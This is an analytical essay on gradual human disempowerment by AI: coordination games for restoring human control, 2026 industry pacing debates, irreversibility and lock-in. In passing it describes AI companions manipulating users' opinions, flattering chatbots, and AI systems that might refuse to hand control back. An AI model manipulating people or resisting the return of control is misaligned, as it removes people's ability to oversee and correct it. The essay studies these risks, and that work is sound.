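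Suppose a side that leaves AI in charge while the other restores control gets 4, because it takes the other's customers. Leaving AI in charge is then better whatever the other side does, bringing 4 instead of 3 if the other restores control and 1 instead of 0 if it does not. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and neither side can rely on the other's promise to restore control, because each gains by breaking its word. An enforceable penalty of more than 1 for leaving AI in charge would solve the problem. With a penalty of 1.5, a side that leaves AI in charge gets 2.5 if the other restores control and −0.5 if it does not, compared with 3 and 0 for restoring control.

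Now suppose it gets only 2, perhaps because the two organisations trade with each other and the slower one buys less. Restoring control is now the better choice if the other does the same, because 3 is more than 2, but it is still worse to restore it alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If an organisation thinks that the other will restore control with probability *p*, it should do so too when

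3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above one half. A trustworthy promise is enough here, since neither side would gain by breaking it.

Trust becomes harder as the number of organisations grows. Suppose that restoring control is worthwhile only if all ten organisations in a group do it. If their decisions are independent, each organisation must be about 93 per cent sure of each of the others to have an even chance that all nine will keep their word. With a hundred organisations, the figure is about 99.3 per cent. Inspections might therefore be necessary even if nobody wants to cheat.

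Repetition can sometimes replace a formal penalty in the prisoner's dilemma. If the two organisations play every year, each can threaten to leave its AI in charge for good after the other cheats. A cheater gains 1 extra in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so the threat works if each organisation values next year's results at least a third as much as this year's. But an organisation that goes bankrupt in the first year cannot carry out its threat in the second. An outside penalty therefore seems more dependable in the veto world.

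Neither remedy helps if stopping would be too harmful even when everyone stops together. If both organisations would get only 0.5 by restoring control, a treaty requiring this would make them worse off. They would first need to train people and build backups.

Three questions could help an investigator tell these situations apart. Would a principal restore human control if it lost nothing by doing so? Would it restore control if it were sure the others would too? Would it support a rule requiring everyone to do so?

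| Reason for disuse | If it were free | If sure of the others | Under a rule for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment | No | No | No |
| Too costly even together | Yes | No | No |
| Temptation to hold out | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lack of trust | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Companies may not answer honestly. A company that hopes to avoid restoring control while its rivals do so has a reason to claim that it would join them. How it has acted when a rival slowed down is better evidence.

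### Restraint in the AI industry in 2026

The leading AI companies faced a version of this problem in 2026. They were deciding how fast to develop AI, not whether to take back control from it, so their experience is better evidence about competition than about the veto world.

In July, employees of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow down together.

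Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later slowed down alone anyway. Amodei (2026), its chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei gave better security and alignment as the main reasons and said that no incident had prompted the decision. He considered six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At least one company therefore had practical control over its own timetable, and the lone restorer's payoff was not yet too bad for anyone to accept.

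Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run probably did little to delay dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's model estimated a median delay in dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though the group thought this slightly too low. The estimate was so much shorter than six weeks because the rest of Anthropic's research continued.

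Amodei also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones, and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that the 14-day wait, if kept up the whole time AI is taking over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and that the longer wait would delay it by about two months. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. During either wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. None of these delays comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei had argued in September could greatly reduce the risks.

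These figures all come from one model of AI progress and are uncertain, but they suggest that restraint is easiest for a company acting alone when it achieves little. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". In the game's terms, verification would help companies that lack trust, but those tempted to hold out would also need to face a penalty.

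Joint restraint drew a legal challenge. Amodei published his first essay calling for a slower pace on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree not to compete (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs did not object to any company slowing down by itself.

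Public promises of this kind might have been enough if the companies were in an assurance game, but the plaintiffs treat such promises as evidence of an illegal deal. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies would have needed a binding agreement with penalties, which would be even more open to legal challenge. Whatever the court decides, the threat of such a suit makes joint restraint riskier.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer warned against leaving AI safety to private, self-serving agreements among the world's most powerful technology companies. This is still a serious concern, because such agreements could concentrate control in a few hands. A public authority could set the rules instead. Amodei had suggested that the US government mediate talks between the companies, or at least make them possible. US mediation would not bind companies in China, and Lifland expects that a slowdown long enough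 to make the risk very small would need an international agreement.

### Ord's three dystopias

In *The Precipice*, Ord sorts unrecoverable dystopias by who wants them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the world they have, but people cannot coordinate to change it. A race to the bottom driven by market forces could produce one. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else, as a global totalitarian state would. In a desired dystopia, people want the world they have but are badly mistaken about its value. For example, they might have replaced themselves with machines that feel nothing.

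If the loss of control were permanent and bad enough to count as a dystopia, that dystopia could be undesired, enforced or desired. It would be undesired if it came from high costs, competition or failed coordination, enforced if it came from concentrated power, and desired if it came from voluntary surrender or a changed culture. Legal surrender would lead to a desired dystopia if the public wanted the law, an enforced one if a ruler imposed it, and an undesired one if each country passed it for fear of falling behind. Later misaligned systems fit none of these types well, because the group imposing its wishes would not be human.

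A real society could contain all three at once. Suppose that of the veto world's thousand most important principals, 500 fear their rivals, 300 are content and 200 answer to a dictator. A treaty with penalties would free the first 500 from that fear. It would also force the 300 to accept a change they do not want, and it would not help the 200 under the dictator unless he signed it too.

### Consent and shaped preferences

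The 300 contented principals may be right to be content. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rejects the assumption that handing decisions to AI must be bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that aligned AI could do better on every count, and that refusing to hand over control might therefore be a grave mistake. If people delegate to such systems after careful thought and can still change their minds, their choice deserves respect.

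It is harder to judge how much weight consent deserves when AI has shaped the preferences behind it, and some influence of this kind seems likely. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes an experiment in which young children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. He also discusses chatbots that flatter their users and reinforce their beliefs because their makers have optimised them to please. A generation raised by such systems might sincerely approve of AI control, as earlier generations did of their kings.

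But parents, schools and advertisers have always shaped what people want, and people don't conclude from this that all consent is void. Whether consent counts depends on how the influence works. Someone who has watched an AI run the pensions ministry well for twenty years has a reason to trust it. If she instead trusts it because her AI companion acts hurt whenever she criticises it, she may feel just as confident, but she has no such reason.

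In a hypothetical referendum, 80 per cent of voters approve of AI control, but only 40 per cent approve in towns that a lottery had chosen to keep human-made news and schooling. AI-made media would seem to account for about half of the approval. This alone would not show manipulation, because the media might have informed people of real benefits. Investigators could tell voters exactly how AI systems had selected their news and then ask them again. If approval stayed near 80 per cent, the consent would look fairly sound. If it fell to 50 per cent, much of that approval had depended on people not knowing how their opinions were formed.

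Such a test becomes impossible once the influence has reached every town. Consent also becomes outdated, since people born after the referendum never voted in it, though they could still use an off switch. For both reasons, approval counts for more where people can still withdraw it, and a board that agrees to give up its off switch removes that option.

### Whether people would notice and resist

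Jedlička's main complaint is that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat the public as passive. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues model the feedback that makes things worse but not the feedback that would slow the process down. People who lose their jobs or independence also organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters recently went on strike for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the workers AI now threatens may be better at organising because many are highly skilled professionals.

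He also expects different countries to take different paths, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate. Some countries might fight over AI before it can replace people. He calls this a "social singularity", the point at which the expectation of advanced AI is enough to provoke a reaction that changes AI's course. The employees' statement and the calls for a slower pace in 2026 were early reactions of this kind, but they fell far short of that point.

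This is a good argument that people would resist disempowerment, but a weaker reason to expect them to win. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Strikes would also lose their force once AGI could do the strikers' work, so resistance would have the best chance before AI had replaced most of the people involved. National differences could help too, if some countries kept enough trained people to show others how to regain control, but those countries would have to withstand competition from the rest.

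The economist Tyler Cowen, whose objections Mowshowitz discusses, thinks AI systems are unlikely to band together against people. He doubts that systems in China and America would collude, and he expects lasting checks and balances among AI systems. Mowshowitz replies that checks and balances among humans do not protect monkeys. He also says the argument never relied on collusion between AI systems. People would need to act together to keep control, and rivalry between the systems makes that harder.

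Other critics argue that honest AI advisers would warn people in time. Shareholders, ministers and voters could ask whether a proposed change would take away their power, and at least some powerful people surely would ask. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few of those people end up with all the power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates gradual disempowerment as about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and suggests that people could respond to the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerged.

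One of Kulveit's co-authors has replied that people can probably prevent AI systems from lying outright, but that much of the harm would come from competition and would not require lies. A chief executive who learns that her company is doing harm to keep up with its rivals can close the department responsible, but the rivals will carry on and her company may fail.

The two-organisation game supports this reply. Both organisations know all the payoffs, yet in the prisoner's dilemma both still leave AI in charge. Honest advisers would be most useful in the assurance game, where they could check whether each side was keeping its promise. In the prisoner's dilemma they would also have to help design a penalty and persuade both sides to accept it. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise pessimistic, concedes that asking a well-aligned AI to solve the problem could work. But he worries that by then people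 may have taken steps they cannot undo, such as making very powerful systems available to everyone.

The critics' hardest question is how the owners would lose their power. If shareholders still own the AI-run companies, collect the profits and can spend them as they like, power has become concentrated among them, but humanity as a whole has not lost it. Mowshowitz answers that to compete, owners would have to let their AI systems act freely, until ownership meant little. That is plausible for decisions about how a company operates, where interference costs money. It is less convincing for the profits, because a shareholder who spends her dividends on a hospital does not slow the company down. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if competition also forced companies to reinvest nearly all their profits in growth, or if AI systems came to decide what shareholders wanted to buy.

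## Deciding whether the loss is permanent

Owners who lost their power in this way might still regain it, perhaps through a treaty, a new law or a retrained workforce. The loss is permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain it. Writers on AI often call such a loss "irreversible", but the word has several meanings, and environmental scientists have had trouble with it for longer. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 articles that relied on the concepts of irreversibility and reversibility, and found that about three quarters never defined them (*The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*).

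### Four senses of "irreversible"

A world can be irreversible in one sense and reversible in another.

| Sense | Example |
|---|---|
| Physically impossible to undo | Humans have died out, so nobody is left to regain control. |
| Impossible for anyone with the power to act | Engineers have removed every off switch, and no person, company or government is able to put them back. |
| Possible only at an unbearable cost | Switching off the AI systems would restore human control but cause a famine. |
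| Possible but very unlikely | All the principals could stop their systems on the same day, but they do not trust one another. |

In the veto world, the off switches work and the principals are allowed to use them, so the loss is not irreversible in either of the first two senses. Whether the consequences of stopping would be unbearable depends on how many principals stop together and what backups they have. The description does establish that they are very unlikely to stop.

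Boudreaux gave RAND three reasons why people who had lost their agency might not get it back. The AI systems in control would have to decide to return it, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complex. These obstacles call for different responses. Training would help people who had lost their skills, but not if AI systems refused to give up control.

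Irreversibility can also depend on how long we are prepared to wait. Buhr and colleagues quote two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. In its fifth assessment report, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. In the sixth, recovery must take substantially longer than the time scale of interest. If the veto world took 30 years to form and would take 300 to undo, it is irreversible under the older definition. Under the newer one, it is irreversible for a minister planning the next few decades but reversible for a philosopher thinking about the next hundred thousand years. Permanent disempowerment concerns the rest of humanity's future, so it requires the philosopher's time scale. Both definitions also include only recovery through natural processes, so they fit ice sheets better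 than societies, which need people to act in order to recover.

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because nobody can get lost time back. A claim of irreversibility therefore needs to specify what people cannot restore. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a civilisation can recover without recreating its old institutions. Sunstein also describes losses that nothing can compensate for because the thing lost was unique, such as a species. If people took back their institutions after 300 years, their loss of control would not have been permanent, even though they might never recover their old crafts or political traditions.

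Sunstein suggests that irreversibility is a matter of degree when the obstacle is cost, since people can restore many damaged things if they spend enough. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a "reversibility threshold", past which rebuilding human expertise would take so much investment, in direct competition with AGI systems, that institutions could not rationally attempt it. The threshold depends partly on what people are willing to give up. A country might spend 5 per cent of its income for twenty years on training people to run its ports and hospitals, but refuse to spend 50 per cent. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. Calling a cost "unbearable" is clearly evaluative, and a later generation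 with cheaper ways of training people might disagree.

Some results that look like proofs of irreversibility hold only while conditions stay the same. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models an organisation that gives each task to whichever human or AI costs least after allowing for risk. If human costs stay fixed and switching is almost free, the organisation never returns a task to a human once an AI can do it for less. The paper notes that retraining, greater AI risk or new regulation could change this. Assuming that none of these will happen may be reasonable over the next two years, but not over the next thousand.

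### The value of a way back

Since nobody can be sure beforehand that a handover of control will go well, a way back is worth paying for. Suppose a society is deciding whether to let AI systems run its institutions. An irrevocable handover has a 90 per cent chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of bringing a loss of 50. Its expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

A revocable handover costs 2 more whatever happens, because the society must keep trained staff and working backups. But if things go badly, people take back control early and lose only 5, besides the 2 they have already spent. It is worth

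0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 − 2 = 6.5

The right to revoke saves 45 in the bad case, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening, so it would be worth giving up as much as 4.5 to get it.

This assumes that people would use the right to take back control. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Judge Breyer, who argued that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly completed project than one that has only started. If people would take back control in only a fraction *q* of the bad cases, the revocable handover is worth 2 + 4.5*q*, which is more than 4 only when *q* is above about 44 per cent. A society that ended up like the veto world, with rights that nobody used, would have paid for the staff and backups without getting any benefit.

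Economists studied similar choices about forests in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging when the costs and benefits are still uncertain. They argued that the expected benefits of logging should be reduced to account for the options it would destroy. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) used the example of a ring road through the public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

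A planner who made this mistake about the handover would see an average gain of 4 and go ahead. But suppose a one-year study costing 1 would reveal whether the handover will go well. The society could then hand over control only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Here that value is 5 before subtracting the cost of the study, because the society can expect 9 with the information and 4 without it.

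Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whatever the decision. That may be true of laboratory tests on AI systems. But if the only way to find out how well an AI runs a ministry is to let it run one, a revocable trial will teach people more than waiting. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) simulated a project whose control could pass back and forth between a person and an AI. The person became more likely to take over after incidents under AI control and to hand the project back after a quiet spell. On the simulation's own scale, which included risk and the cost of human work, this arrangement scored about 4.5 points higher than leaving the AI in charge throughout and about 1.4 points higher than leaving the person in charge throughout.

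AI advisers might overlook the value of such flexibility. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that most AI systems are built to maximise expected value in a one-shot calculation, which biases them towards irreversible action. This seems truer of simple optimisers than of current language models, which can explain quasi-option value when asked. A board considering giving up its off switch would still do well to ask its AI advisers about it.

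Keeping options open can also be a mistake. Sunstein stresses that there may be irreversible losses on every side. If AI-run hospitals would save 100,000 lives a year, a ten-year delay would lead to a million deaths that no later decision could reverse. He also notes that people sometimes benefit from giving up flexibility, as Ulysses did with the Sirens, and a permanent ban on slavery could be a commitment of this kind. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the economic argument for keeping options open applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

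### The recovery chance over time

Let *h* be the chance that people regain practical control in a given year if they have not already done so. If *h* is the same every year, the loss lasts at least *T* years with probability

(1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>

Small differences in *h* matter a great deal over long periods:

| Yearly recovery chance | Lasts a century | Lasts a millennium | Lasts a million years |
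|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 100 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99% |

If humanity had a 1 in 10,000 chance of regaining control each year, a person born after the loss would almost certainly die before that happened, but humanity would almost certainly regain control within a million years.

Lost skills could make recovery this slow. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model a society's skill *H*, which runs from 0 to 1, when it delegates a share *D* of its work to AI:

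d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first term represents learning through practice and the second represents forgetting. The 0.01 stands for people's ability to relearn a skill from almost nothing. Without it, a society that had lost all its skill could never recover. Park and colleagues put the time scale of recovery at 1/(0.01α). They estimate a learning rate of 0.013 a year from school mathematics scores in 15 countries. If α has that value, the time scale is about 7,700 years.

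But that figure is extrapolated from the initial speed of learning, and learning in the model speeds up as skill returns. If people stopped delegating altogether, they would go from no skill to half of full skill in about 350 years under the same equation. Neither number is a forecast, because school scores are a poor guide to how fast a society could relearn how to run its ports. Park and colleagues describe the dependency as irreversible, but their equation allows a slow recovery if people can start practising again. In their simulations, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserved 92 per cent more skill than the baseline.

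Over an endless future, any constant *h* above zero makes recovery certain, because (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup> shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. So a loss can be permanent only if *h* is zero, *h* falls over time, or humanity dies out before recovering. Suppose humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out each year. People then have about a 91 per cent chance of regaining control before extinction if *h* is 1 per cent, and about a 9 per cent chance if *h* is 0.01 per cent.

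The recovery chance might fall because backups decay, the last trained people die or new technologies make control harder to regain. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent a year and shrinks continuously by 5 per cent a year. Added up over all future time, it comes to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and the chance of never recovering is *e*<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 82 per cent. The result depends heavily on the rate of shrinkage:

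| Yearly shrinkage of a recovery chance that starts at 1% | Chance of never recovering |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 5% | 82% |
| 20% | 95% |

The yearly chance of recovering control can also fall towards zero too slowly to make the loss permanent. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent and falls to half that after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on. The loss then has a 9 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a million, but people are still certain to recover control eventually. An estimate of today's chance is therefore of little use without an estimate of how fast it is changing.

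Recovery may not last, either. If each year people without control have a 1 per cent chance of regaining it, and people with control have a 4 per cent chance of losing it, then in the long run people will lack control about 80 per cent of the time, even though no single loss is permanent.

### Whether possible cooperation rules out permanence

The principals of the veto world could end their predicament by acting together to shut the AI systems down. One argument is that the loss is not permanent while this remains possible, however long AI-run organisations last with the vetoes unused. On this view, the loss would become permanent only if something made a shutdown impossible before people managed to agree on one, for example if the off switches disappeared.

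A long loss of control need not be permanent. A working veto is valuable even if nobody has used it for decades, because the principals could act as soon as they agreed.

But principals who "might still coordinate" may be very unlikely to do so. Suppose recovery requires a thousand principals to agree in the same year, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing in any given year. Nothing prevents them from agreeing, but the chance that they all do is less than 1 in 10<sup>45</sup> each year, so the expected wait is far longer than the age of the universe. Real principals would watch one another, and in an assurance game like the one between the two organisations, each new member of an agreement would give the others more reason to join. Their chances could therefore be far better, but anyone who claims this would need to show it.

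The argument also leaves out the possibility that the yearly chance of recovery is falling. If that chance starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by 5 per cent of its value each year, people will probably never regain control, even though cooperation remains possible in every future year.

Permanent disempowerment, as defined here, requires only that no realistic route back remains. A defender could reply that a loss is not permanent just because nobody ever reverses it, and this would be right if "permanent" meant that nobody could reverse it. Under the definition used here, the question is how unlikely recovery must be before it no longer counts as realistic. Any threshold needs a period as well as a probability. Suppose a route counts as realistic if it offers at least a 5 per cent chance of recovery within the period. This requires a constant yearly chance of about 1 in 2,000 for a century,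 1 in 20,000 for a millennium, and 1 in 20 million for a million years. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would therefore fail the test for a century but pass it for a millennium.

Because permanence concerns the whole future, the longest period seems the right one to use, and over that period even a tiny yearly chance of regaining control counts if it lasts. But nobody can confidently estimate a yearly chance of 1 in 20 million. It therefore seems sensible to also ask whether someone can describe a route to regaining control, including who would propose a joint stop, how the principals would check on one another, and how hospitals would keep running. If a known obstacle blocks one of these steps, defenders of the route should explain how people might remove it.

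### Evidence of permanence

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that neither a failure to recover by a particular date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that a loss is permanent. In their view, anyone who claims permanence must explain why control would remain impossible to restore.

A long failure to recover is still some evidence that the loss is permanent. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that the yearly chance of recovery is 1 per cent, 0.01 per cent or zero, and 500 years then pass without a recovery. The probability that the chance is 1 per cent falls from a third to about 0.3 per cent, but the other two possibilities remain almost equally likely, with a probability of about 49 per cent for the 0.01 per cent chance and 51 per cent for zero. With a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent, the loss would almost certainly end within 100,000 years, while with a chance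 of zero it would never end. To show from waiting alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly chance was below 1 in 100 million, people would have to wait about 300 million years.

Evidence that the loss is permanent would therefore have to come mostly from studying the obstacles to recovery. Buhr and colleagues quote Rosier and co-authors, who say that without prior knowledge of a system, researchers generally cannot tell whether it has passed a tipping point unless they reverse the pressure on it and see how it responds. People could run a similar test on a small part of society. If a shipping company and its rivals switched off their AI systems for a month, they would learn more about how to regain control than they would from another century of leaving their vetoes unused. A failed test would show them what to fix, but a successful one would not prove that armies could switch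 off their systems too.

Chin and colleagues argue that people can recover from a loss of control caused by AI only if they have systems at every relevant level to absorb failures, reset and rebuild. An investigator could check whether the pensions ministry and the government above it have such systems. If the systems were missing, a quick recovery would be unlikely. To show that the loss was permanent, the investigator would also have to explain why nobody could build them later.

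Whether a loss is permanent also depends on the skills, institutions and political standing that people would need to reclaim their decisions. Moon and Boudreaux hope that their measures of decisive coalitions will help identify the point beyond which a loss could become irreversible. But those measures describe who can settle decisions now, so finding that point would also require evidence on whether people could rebuild what they had lost. Formal complaints procedures are weak evidence that they could. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that an institution can use such procedures for "legitimacy laundering", in which it appears to take objections seriously and so wins acceptance for handing even more decisions to AI.

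Statistics about recovery can also mislead. Suppose that 60 of 100 possible losses of control would be recoverable and 40 permanent, and that a new safety policy prevents 50 of the recoverable ones and 10 of the permanent ones. Of the 40 losses that remain, 30 are permanent. The permanent share has risen from 40 to 75 per cent, even though the policy has made permanent loss less likely. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about catastrophes, and recommend looking at the overall risk as well as the chance of recovery.

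A judgment about whether the loss is permanent can also affect the recovery chance. Buhr and colleagues observe that classifying an environmental change as irreversible can strongly influence whether people try to address it. If the principals of the veto world became convinced they had lost control for good, they would have little reason to keep paying for backups and training, and the recovery chance would fall.

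## Deciding whether the loss is a lock-in

People in the veto world who called their loss of control a lock-in could mean several things. An economist might mean that organisations run by people can no longer compete with those run by AI. Writers on humanity's long-term future might mean that nobody can restore human control, or only that it is very unlikely to return.

### How a technology becomes locked in

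The economist W. Brian Arthur used the idea of lock-in in the 1980s to explain how a technology can take over a market without being the best one. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers don't mind which side of the road they use. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else joins it. A small payment to individual drivers would then be unlikely to make them switch, since switching would put them in the path of oncoming traffic.

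In his model, people choose between technologies A and B one at a time, in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives payoffs adapted from the best-known version of the model, which Arthur published in 1989. Someone who prefers B starts out getting 10 from B and 8 from A, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. She therefore compares

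8 + 0.1*n*<sub>A</sub> with 10 + 0.1*n*<sub>B</sub>

where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of people who have already chosen each. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, she chooses A despite her own taste. So does everyone after her, and the lead keeps growing.

Until then the lead rises and falls at random, and with these payoffs one side wins after a little over 400 adopters on average. Each technology has an even chance at the start, but an early lead of 10 raises A's chance of winning to about three in four. The outcome is path dependent, meaning it depends on which earlier events happened to occur.

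The winning lead, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes as "a point of no return", is irreversible only while the payoffs stay the same. Suppose technology A leads B by 100 adoptions. People who prefer B now get 8 more from A than from B, and people who prefer A get 12 more. A subsidy of 5 for choosing B would have no effect, but with a subsidy of 13 everyone would choose B. After 121 subsidised adoptions B would lead by 21, and the subsidy could stop. Arthur likewise notes that small subsidies to road or rail fail to revive the mode that has fallen behind, while large ones can drive out the winner. Governments can also coordinate a change directly, as Sweden did when it moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in 1967.

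Lock-in also depends on how much people gain from choosing what others have chosen. *Competing Technologies* (2010) simulated a market of 10,000 adopters. Lock-in always occurred with the original gains, but often did not when they were halved.

The worse technology can win. In another of Arthur's examples, A starts at 10 and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after her. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if the same people had chosen it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page credits Arthur with showing that the market picks the best technology only under certain conditions.

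The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people who can see such an outcome coming have good reason to prevent it. B's owner, for example, could sell B below cost at first and raise the price later. If preventing or correcting the outcome would cost more than it was worth, they argued, staying with A is efficient. Puffert replies that people often lack this foresight, especially about new and untested technologies. He adds that Liebowitz and Margolis's classification leaves out who wins and who loses. That omission matters in the veto world, where leaving AI in charge might be cheapest for the boards but bad for everybody else.

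Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's equation to people deciding whether to check what AI systems produce for them. The value to each person of a way of working A is

*U*<sub>A</sub> = *P*<sub>A</sub>/*C*<sub>A</sub> + *rn*<sub>A</sub>

where *P*<sub>A</sub> is the quality of the results, *C*<sub>A</sub> the effort they take, *n*<sub>A</sub> the number of people who work this way, and *r* the gain from each of them. Hila's main change is to let quality fall once many people delegate, because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them.

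Suppose 100 people use an AI system and *r* is 0.03. Checking its work gives a quality of 8 for an effort of 2, which is worth 4. Accepting its work unchecked gives a quality of 6 for an effort of 1, which is worth 6, so the first users don't check and the rest follow. By the time all 100 have stopped checking, quality has fallen to 3, but each user gains another 3 from working as the others do, so each still gets 6. Each would get 7 if they all checked, but anyone who checked alone would get only about 4.

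Hila calls this "delegation lock-in" and thinks it may be only temporarily stable. In the example, if errors pushed quality below about 1, a person who checked alone would do better than the others, and the lock-in would begin to break, perhaps after only a few years.

### Lock-in over the long term

Writers on the long-term future have much longer periods in mind. Ord uses "lock-in" for a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) uses the word similarly on a smaller scale, for a strict form of path dependence that puts the alternatives out of reach. Both definitions concern what people can do.

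Other definitions are about what will happen. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "lock-in" to mean that key features of a society stay fixed indefinitely, possibly for billions of years. He acknowledges how uncertain this is, and *Weak point in "most important century"* presents lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important ever.

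Value lock-in is narrower, because it concerns only what those in power want. Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021) considers an AGI that permanently fixes its own goals, and treats values as locked in when they are the stable values of a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defines value lock-in as one value system, or one set of them, taking over the world and persisting for an extremely long time. This does not require a single ruler, since a hundred independent governments could meet the condition if they all held the same ideology. MacAskill, as quoted in Robin Hanson's review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, expects such values to last because a value system would face much less pressure to change if it were the only one in the world.

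Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead say in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. Suppose that five constitutions each have a 20 per cent chance of governing the world in the distant future. A world government then adopts one of them and builds AI systems to enforce it. If that constitution's chance rises to 96 per cent and the others' chances fall to 1 per cent each, the choice of constitution is locked in.

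Finnveden and his co-authors define these chances as the forecasts of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still cannot predict processes such as the weather. An ordinary person can therefore be unsure whether a lock-in has happened. For example, she might think it 50 per cent likely that the observer would give the constitution a 96 per cent chance.

They define global value lock-in in the same way. Before it, powerful actors might end up with many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt others. A lock-in that eventually ends, for example when an alien civilisation arrives after a billion years, still counts if it lasts millions of years or more and greatly affects the value of the long-run future.

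### Being unable to change and being unlikely to

These definitions differ most on whether a lock-in is something nobody can change or something that very probably will not change. Ord's wording suggests the first. Finnveden and his co-authors chose the second because a definition based on ability has to specify who has which options, which is difficult when someone has built the relevant beings to dislike certain changes.

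A constitution might be guarded by a million AI systems that could repeal it in an afternoon but were designed to want to preserve it. The guards can change the constitution in the sense that they have the physical means. In another sense they can't, because repeal is not a live option for them, just as selling her child is not a live option for a devoted parent. Whether the constitution counts as "almost impossible to change" depends on which sense is used, but its chance of surviving another million years is the same either way.

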